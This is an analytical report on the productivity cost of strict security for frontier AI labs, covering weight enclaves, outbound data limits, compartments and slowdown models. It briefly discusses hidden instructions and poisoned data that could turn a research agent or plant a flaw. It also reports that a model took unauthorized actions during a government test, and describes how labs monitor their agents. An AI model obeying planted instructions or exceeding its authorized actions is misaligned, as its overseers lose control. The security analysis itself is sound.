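In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos (2016) drew on 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses from two large organizations. He found that staff who thought the official measures reduced output too much often devised their own security instead of ignoring it, for example by adapting an existing tool or relying on a colleague they trusted. He called this shadow security. *Comply or die is dead* reports a related set of interviews with 126 employees, whose reasons for breaking rules included a conflict between security and getting their work done.

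When some staff work around a security rule, the rule can slow everyone else down without preventing leaks. Suppose a company blocks a file-sharing site and offers an approved service that takes 20 minutes to use. Most staff use the approved service and lose the time, but a few in a hurry send files to their personal email, which puts the files on computers the company doesn't control. If 500 people each have an independent 1 percent chance of doing this in a year, the chance that at least one does is over 99 percent.

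Some workarounds are harmless. NIST staff grouped tasks that needed the same system so they had to log in only once, which delayed some tasks but broke no rule. Others jiggled the mouse to keep the screen from locking, which defeats the purpose of the lock. They generally believed that their methods didn't endanger the organization, but people who don't know the threat can't judge this well. The slides on the compliance budget mention a British railway company that printed a brochure with a photograph of passwords on a whiteboard.

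Workarounds also hide some of the output lost to security rules. An auditor who compares a team's output before and after a new rule may find almost no change and conclude that the rule doesn't slow work, when half the team is ignoring it. The full loss appears only if the company makes the rule impossible to evade, for example by moving the files to an air-gapped network. So figures from organizations with loose enforcement are a poor guide to how much a strictly isolated network would reduce output.

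The remedy is usually to make the approved method nearly as convenient as the forbidden one. Livermore copies public software packages every night, so a programmer can install what she needs the next morning and has little reason to smuggle it in. A physical barrier can then stop the remaining cases with less disruption to work.

### Reviews of the laboratories' science

No expert panel has quantified the effect of security on the weapons laboratories, but several have judged the quality of their work. At Congress's request, the National Research Council reviewed all three laboratories, reporting on their management in 2012 and on their science and engineering in 2013. It found the scientific work generally strong and most harshly criticized the laboratories' relationship with NNSA. It said that trust had broken down and that officials supervised the work so closely, with so many approvals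 and reports, that they were hindering research. The reviewers also worried about ageing facilities and about how difficult it had become to do experiments.

Security appears in this account mainly as one source of the distrust. Past lapses in security, safety and financial management had convinced people in Washington that the laboratories could not run themselves, so it is hard to divide the blame between security and paperwork. If an official demands three extra signatures because somebody once lost a disk, the delay looks like bureaucracy to the scientist, though a security failure caused it. Isolated networks and locked rooms were not the reviewers' main complaint, perhaps because scientists who work with them every day had stopped mentioning them.

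The laboratories' good reputation is also weaker evidence for strict security than it seems. In 1999, a board that advised the president on intelligence titled its report on the Energy Department *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*. If the title was fair, the laboratories did some of their best work while enforcing their rules badly. A review panel can tell whether a laboratory's science is good, but it can't tell how much better the science might have been without comparing it to a laboratory with the same people and looser rules.

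### Why better figures are hard to get

A good estimate of the effect of security rules needs a comparison group, which is rarely available because governments usually tighten rules at every site at once. The pathogen study used *Klebsiella* research for comparison, but *Klebsiella* researchers, unlike those studying the regulated pathogens, had not just received a large increase in funding. Gross could make a better estimate only because the Patent Office happened to lift thousands of secrecy orders on the same day.

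Both studies also depended on output that the public could eventually see. If a physicist moves from open research to weapons design, her published papers may stop, although she may be working harder. A laboratory could count her classified reports instead, but splitting one report into three would raise the count without any additional research. Trading firms have the same measurement problem because their useful results are strategies that outsiders will not see.

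People who dislike strict rules also leave, or never apply, which distorts any survey of those who remain. Suppose a set of rules reduces output by 5 percent for half of the staff and by 25 percent for the other half, who find them unbearable. The average loss is 15 percent. If the second group resigns, a survey the next year will show a loss of only 5 percent, and the organization may think its staff have adjusted. But it will have lost half of its people, and the survey won't count the work they would have done. The higher turnover among anthrax and Ebola researchers may be partly this effect, though some of those who left were probably students who had finished their degrees.

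Changes in security also tend to coincide with other changes. French anthrax researchers faced new rules on laboratory safety, animal experiments and genetic engineering at about the same time as the security rules. In the United States, government agencies that worked with dangerous pathogens added programs stricter than the law required, according to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*. The punched-card group at Los Alamos, which got several times faster after Feynman told its operators about the bomb, had also recently received new machines and a new boss.

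An experiment could avoid most of these problems. A company could give a random half of its programmers locked-down computers for three months and compare their output with that of the rest. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, perhaps partly because programmers' output varies so widely that it would take many people. If the standard deviation of output is half the average, a company would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 10 percent loss, and about 100 in each to detect a 20 percent loss. Comparing each person with their own earlier work would take fewer people, if their projects and tools stayed much the same. A large AI developer has enough technical staff to try it, and could start with controls that it can switch on and off for one team at a time, such as remote desktops and blocked websites.

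## How a frontier AI research project would run under these rules

No AI developer seems to have run a frontier project under the strictest of these rules and published the results, so this section follows one ordinary experiment through the rules to see where they would delay it. The most detailed version of the rules is the draft SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. They wrote it mainly for a company close to automating AI research, whose newest model would be more valuable for doing research than as a product.

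### The network in the draft standard

Under the draft, a company does its most sensitive work on an air-gapped network. The network can cover several sites, so a researcher in San Francisco could use a distant data center. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in case one has a flaw.

This network contains weight enclaves, smaller isolated zones that hold the most valuable models. Any system that reads the weights directly has to run in an enclave, whether it trains a model, runs it to get answers or studies its internals. Enclave computers run only signed code, meaning programs the company has tested and marked with a cryptographic signature that the chips check. Nobody may write and run code interactively there. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and anything too large to send at that speed has to leave on encrypted drives. Each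 enclave occupies a single building, and no network connects enclaves directly to each other.

The rules are looser in the rest of the network, where researchers and AI agents can run code that no person has reviewed, as long as it stays in a sealed-off environment with few privileges. This exception does more than any other part of the draft to keep the rules from slowing research.

The rooms resemble a SCIF. They have no windows, wireless devices, cameras or microphones, so a researcher can't hold a video call with colleagues at another site. Two authorized people must be present at all times, so a researcher can work late only if a colleague stays too.

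Because the network has no outside connection, the models on it can't serve customers. Thiergart (2025, *Security*), in a talk ten months before the draft, listed as an open problem whether companies could keep running models for users at all under SL5. A developer would probably sell somewhat weaker models from ordinary data centers and keep its best one for its own research. That would reduce revenue more than research speed, at least until the company needed the money for chips.

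Companies can't yet follow the whole draft because it calls for chips that hide their memory from the host computer and resist physical tampering, which commercial chips don't fully do. Manufacturers need years to add these features.

### One experiment from idea to result

Suppose a researcher has an idea for making training cheaper. She reads recent papers, changes the training code with an AI assistant, installs a package, runs small tests, launches a large run, examines the trained model and tells her colleagues what she found. The table shows how the rules would delay her project, which takes 60 days under loose rules. The durations are invented, but the delays come roughly where the rules would cause them.

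| Step | Rules that affect it | Days now | Days under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading papers | Screening of everything from outside | 3 | 4 |
| Editing code with an AI assistant | No outside assistants | 5 | 6 |
| Installing packages | Review, then copying across the air gap | 1 | 2 |
| Small tests | Sealed-off environments | 11 | 12 |
| Large training run | Signed code, a second person's approval | 30 | 31 |
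| Examining the model | Signed code, no interactive work, data limit | 8 | 16 |
| Sharing findings | Compartments, secure rooms | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | 60 | 75 |

The project takes 25 percent longer, so its speed falls by 20 percent. More than half of the extra time comes from examining the model.

Reading is slower because Thiergart and colleagues treat text that could mislead an AI model as a kind of malicious software. A hidden instruction in a document might turn a research agent against the company, and poisoned training data might plant a flaw that an attacker could use later. Papers, code, images and datasets therefore wait in a separate staging area until automatic screening clears them, and people check whatever it flags. For a single paper this could take seconds. But if a company brought in 10 billion documents for training and the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, people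 would have 10 million to check. At a minute each, that would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work, which is presumably why the draft lets companies check only a sample. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet reliably detect such material when a skilled attacker has made it, so the company couldn't be sure that the screening works.

The rules barely interfere with using an AI assistant, since a developer can run its own model inside the boundary. The draft also puts little burden on small tests, which matters because a researcher runs so many of them. The large run requires signed code and a second person's approval, but only once for a run that takes a month.

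Examining the trained model is much harder. Researchers who study the inside of a model usually run many short experiments, often minutes apart, and use each result to choose the next. In an enclave, each new script would have to be tested and signed before it could run. She could build her tools on a smaller, less sensitive model outside the enclave, much as Livermore's physicists test programs on an open machine before they use El Capitan, and move only the finished tools inside. This wouldn't work if the behavior she is studying appears only in the largest model.

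The company could also sign one flexible tool that answers many kinds of questions, so she wouldn't need a new signature each time. But the tool could also help an attacker. Thiergart and colleagues worry that someone could chain approved operations, each harmless alone, to extract data that no single operation would release.

The effect of the compartments is the hardest to measure in days. If a colleague in another compartment has already found that her idea fails, she may spend the whole 60 days finding that out again. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out the ISL5 ban on belonging to two top compartments as particularly difficult for AI research, because researchers often have to combine findings from several areas. Thiergart said in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalization typical of secret US government programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs" in the AI industry.

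### The limit on outgoing data

The limit on data leaving an enclave works because model weights are very large and most useful answers are small. Even an attacker who controlled every computer inside could take the weights out only as fast as the hardware allowed. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact limit to each company.

Suppose a model takes up one terabyte, or a trillion bytes, and the company wants a thief to need at least a year to copy it out. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the enclave could send out at most about 32,000 bytes a second. AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words that average about four bytes in English, so the limit would be about 8,000 tokens a second.

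The limit is high enough for human readers. A person reads around 250 words a minute, or five to six tokens a second, so about 1,400 people could read continuously within it. If 1,000 researchers each spent three hours of an eight-hour day reading the model's answers, they would use about a quarter of the limit.

AI agents would reach the limit much sooner. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second uses as much of the limit as nine people reading, and 160 such agents would use all of it. A company that automates its research may want far more agents. Ten thousand would need about two megabytes a second, and at that rate a thief could copy the whole model in less than six days.

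The draft suggests two ways to send less data out of the enclave. The first is to remove an agent's reasoning, which makes up much of what it writes, before its answer leaves. If nine-tenths of the output is reasoning, the same limit would serve 1,600 agents instead of 160. The second is to have the best model send out only plans for experiments, which weaker models outside the enclave would carry out. That would save a lot of bandwidth, but the weaker models would do most of the programming.

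A larger model allows a looser limit on outgoing data. At 320 kilobytes a second, a ten-terabyte model would still take a year to copy, though a thief might halve that time by storing each weight less precisely to shrink the file. If several enclaves held copies of the same model, a thief who could take a fifth of the full-size file from each of five enclaves at once could copy it in 73 days, so the company would have to set the enclaves' limits together.

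Researchers who study a model's internals want far more data than its answers contain. A large model might represent each token as 10,000 numbers at each stage of its calculation. At two bytes per number, recording one stage for a million tokens produces 20 gigabytes, the enclave's whole allowance for a week. Researchers therefore have to run their analysis inside the enclave, with signed code, and export only the conclusions.

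For large transfers, carrying a drive is much faster than using the capped connection. A terabyte carried to another building in two hours moves at about 139 megabytes a second, more than 4,000 times the example limit. But training one model across several sites normally requires the sites to exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues say such training might prove impossible under their rules, though they speculate that sites could instead exchange updates once a day by drive. If training across sites is impossible, a company would have to fit its largest training runs into one building.

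### Two ways to estimate the slowdown

The first model needs only two numbers. Let f be the share of a project's time that goes to work affected by the rules, and let s be how many times as long that work takes under them. Then the overall speed, compared with a project without the rules, is

1 / ((1 − f) + f × s)

If the rules affect 30 percent of the work and make that part take one and a half times as long, the project runs at 1/(0.7 + 0.45), or about 87 percent, of its normal speed.

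| Share of work affected | 1.2 times as long | 1.5 times as long | 3 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% slower | 5% slower | 17% slower |
| 30% | 6% slower | 13% slower | 38% slower |
| 60% | 11% slower | 23% slower | 55% slower |

The rules affect a much larger share of the work in some projects than in others. If the large run in the invented project took 90 days instead of 30, the rules would slow the project by 11 percent instead of 20. Without a large run, they would slow it by about 32 percent. A company could therefore find the rules tolerable when training new models but miserable when studying models it already has.

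The second model deals with waiting. Researchers often work in rounds of trying something, looking at the result and correcting it. If a round takes two hours and the rules add a two-hour wait, the researcher completes half as many rounds in a day. The same wait before a three-day run adds less than 3 percent to the total time.

| Length of one round | Rounds lost to a 2-hour wait | Rounds lost to a 10-minute wait |
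|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 8% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 2% |
| 3 days | 3% | Less than 1% |

A company should therefore work hardest on shortening the waits that interrupt short rounds. Automatic testing and signing that took ten minutes instead of two hours would remove most of the loss for anyone whose rounds last a few hours. JIDO, the Pentagon group, made a similar change when it approved the process instead of each update. Faster testing and signing would help less for someone exploring a model in five-minute rounds, who needs to work interactively.

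These percentages overstate the loss for a researcher who can do other work while she waits. If she has four experiments going, she can work on the second while the first waits for a signature. The percentages are more accurate when each step depends on the one before it, as in debugging.

### Computing power and researcher time

When a project is waiting for chips, the time its staff spend at the locker matters little. Companies don't publish how much of their projects' time goes to waiting for chips and how much to waiting for people, so any value of f is partly a guess, and f is changing quickly.

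In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on its progress toward AI that improves itself. CFR, a foreign policy institute, describes the report as significant, and the Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* summarizes some of its figures. Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, could reliably complete tasks that take people four minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks that take them 12 hours. The report also cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the gain from speeding up one part of a system is limited by the share of total time that part takes. The formula above applies the same rule to a slowdown.

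As AI takes over the programming, security delays will make up a larger share of a project's time. Suppose a project consists of ten days of programming, ten days of computing and two days of security waits, so the waits take 9 percent of the total. If agents cut the programming to one day, the project takes 13 days and the waits take 15 percent, even though the rules are no stricter. Agents could also reduce the waits by testing code or screening documents, though the company would then be relying on AI to guard against AI.

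Rules that affect chips deserve more attention than they get, because people don't notice the loss. The draft requires companies to encrypt the traffic between chips. Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate how much this would slow the chips, but if it slowed them by 5 percent, a 90-day training run would take almost five days longer. Enclaves also divide up a company's computing power, so chips in one may sit idle while jobs wait in another. In a project limited by computing power, idle chips would matter far more than searches at the door.

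Better methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain a year. If the rules slowed that work by 13 percent, the yearly gain would be about 2.6 times instead of three. The company would need about 15 percent more chips after one year to make up the difference, and 33 percent more after two. This assumes that improvements arrive in proportion to research speed, which nobody knows to be true, but it suggests that even a well-funded company would notice the loss.

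Anthropic seems to treat both people and chips as scarce. When it postponed its next large training run in November, it also moved more than 100 technical staff who had worked on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It would have had less reason to move them if chips were the only limit on its research.

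### Where RAND's experts disagreed

The 20 specialists behind RAND's insight scale rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each kind of attack was for each class of attacker. They also judged how well particular defenses would work, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues interviewed eight experts at more length. As far as the published method shows, nobody asked them to estimate lost working time.

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels, about dividing information into compartments and about the danger from insiders. They argued most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. They generally didn't deny that strong security was needed or that it would have serious drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justified the drawbacks for a particular organization.

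The panelists' views on physical security differed by career. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were worth the money, while most from intelligence considered them essential against a foreign state. Each group may be right about what it knows. Intelligence officers have seen how spies work and have seen people do good work in such rooms, though probably not AI research. Only one panelist specialized in AI research, so the panel's agreement that costs are high is more reliable than any guess about their size.

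RAND expects securing algorithmic insights to hurt productivity more than securing weights, because weights can be locked up as a file, while protecting insights requires a company to regulate conversations. At ISL5, RAND allows no exceptions to the operating rules, even when systems fail. If a training run crashed at night and the only person who understood the fault was at home, the run would wait until she came in.

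### What developers have already done

Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that some were still well below that. Since then, several companies have adopted milder versions of the draft's rules.

The Financial Times reported OpenAI's security changes in the summer of 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection. It also divided projects into "tents." During development of the o1 model, only staff who had been given access could discuss the project with the people working on it. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds that the company air-gapped parts of its infrastructure and introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive rooms. One employee, quoted by the chip-design site Design & Reuse, called the arrangement very tight and complained that "you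 either had everything or nothing." An OpenAI spokesperson denied that any particular breach had led to the changes, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

OpenAI's tent didn't prevent an important result, since o1 came out in September 2024 and started the industry's turn to models that reason at length before answering. But the tent didn't give OpenAI a long lead, as the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek had reportedly used the outputs of OpenAI's models to develop its systems, and it hadn't commented on the accusation. If the accusation is true, the tent didn't protect against the method DeepSeek used, because anyone with an account can collect a public model's answers.

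Anthropic has introduced a version of the data limit. It says it restricts outgoing traffic from its internal systems so that an attempt to copy the weights would stand out and its systems could block it. It expects to lower the limit over time until a thief would find it very hard to finish before anyone noticed. This is weaker than the fixed hardware limit in the draft because it depends partly on detection. To set it up, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its monitoring. A company that adopted the draft would have to do that work anyway, and could do it years earlier without slowing researchers much.

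The same safeguards include control over the software on staff computers, formal procedures for changing code, and approval by two people for sensitive actions. Anthropic designed them to protect against non-state attackers, so they are evidence that a company can do frontier research at about RAND's third security level, but they provide little evidence about research at the fifth.

Google DeepMind's published plans in 2025 were less ambitious than the task force's. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, objected that the company intended only SL2 protection for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. Nevo also criticized OpenAI for not committing to any concrete security measures for comparable models.

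Developers have also stopped work after incidents, as Los Alamos did. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government cybersecurity test. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in August. According to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, OpenAI later said it monitored its Astra model for risky actions whenever it was used as an agent, including in training, and tested more capable models in isolated environments. Two weeks is about 4 percent of a year, but both companies stopped only part of their training, so the loss was probably smaller.

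Amodei wrote that Anthropic later postponed its next training run mainly to improve the security around the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its goals match what its makers intend. No incident prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The pause may set Anthropic back less than this suggests, since the chips set aside for the run could do other work in the meantime. Installing intrusive controls during a planned pause also disrupts less work, because the researchers most affected are already waiting.

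### Whether a 10 percent slowdown pays

*Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, argues that a 10 percent slowdown may be worth it for the country even if it isn't for one company. The claim about companies is easy to check against Amodei's account of the race. A company with a three-month lead that ran 10 percent slower than its rivals would lose 1.2 months of progress a year, so its lead would last two and a half years. With a 25 percent slowdown, the lead would last one year.

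The company would also get only part of the benefit of its tighter security. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in an AI system to exploit in wartime, which would not hurt the developer in peacetime. If only one company tightens its security, a spy can look for similar techniques at another. A company acting alone would fall behind its competitors without protecting the country very much.

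For the country, the answer depends on how much a rival gains from theft. Suppose a rival country working alone would advance at 60 percent of the American speed, and leaks currently let it make up half of the difference, raising its speed to 80 percent. After two years, the United States would be ahead by 4.8 months of progress. The table shows how security rules would change this lead, measured in months of progress at the original American speed.

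| Security rules | American lead after two years |
|---|---|
| No new rules | 4.8 months |
| 10% slower, all leaks stopped | 7.2 months |
| 10% slower, half the leaks stopped | 5.4 months |
| 25% slower, all leaks stopped | 3.6 months |
| 25% slower, half the leaks stopped | 2.7 months |

On these assumptions, a 10 percent slowdown is worth it even if the rules stop only half the leaks, but a 25 percent slowdown isn't worth it even if they stop all of them. In Aschenbrenner's extreme case, where everything is stolen, the lead without security would be zero, so even the 25 percent slowdown would be worth it. His conclusion is therefore sound if nearly everything leaks or the slowdown is small, but he didn't establish either condition.

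The situation he started from has also changed. In 2024 he wrote that American research was far ahead, and he expected American companies to be years ahead by default if they kept their secrets. Amodei now puts their lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The size of the lead doesn't show why it shrank. If leaks narrowed the gap, better security would have been worth a great deal. If Chinese developers narrowed it mostly through their own work, or by collecting public models' answers, locking down the laboratories would achieve less than he hoped.

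The table also leaves out sudden theft. Aschenbrenner worried most that a rival would steal a model capable of automating AI research just before the Americans could use it, which would wipe out their whole lead. Weight enclaves address this danger directly and mostly burden the people who examine models, while compartments for algorithmic insights burden nearly everyone and protect against a slower loss. So there is a better case for adopting strong weight security early than for imposing the strictest rules on what researchers may tell each other.

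Rules that bind every company would remove the disadvantage of acting alone. Amodei has proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of frontier development. He also wants AI to advance more slowly for a while, so he would see some loss of speed as partly a benefit. But American law can't slow companies in other countries, and those companies could benefit from a slower American industry.

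Nevo proposes that the government develop the tools for Security Level 5 (SL5) in advance and decide later whether to use them. He argues that this would not in itself slow AI progress. The SL5 task force has the same aim, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* sets a goal of switching the protections on in three to six months.

The government may give companies little time to comply. According to CFR, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic late on a Friday afternoon in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns. An AI developer that received a similar order for its research network would have to cut off many of its own scientists before Monday.
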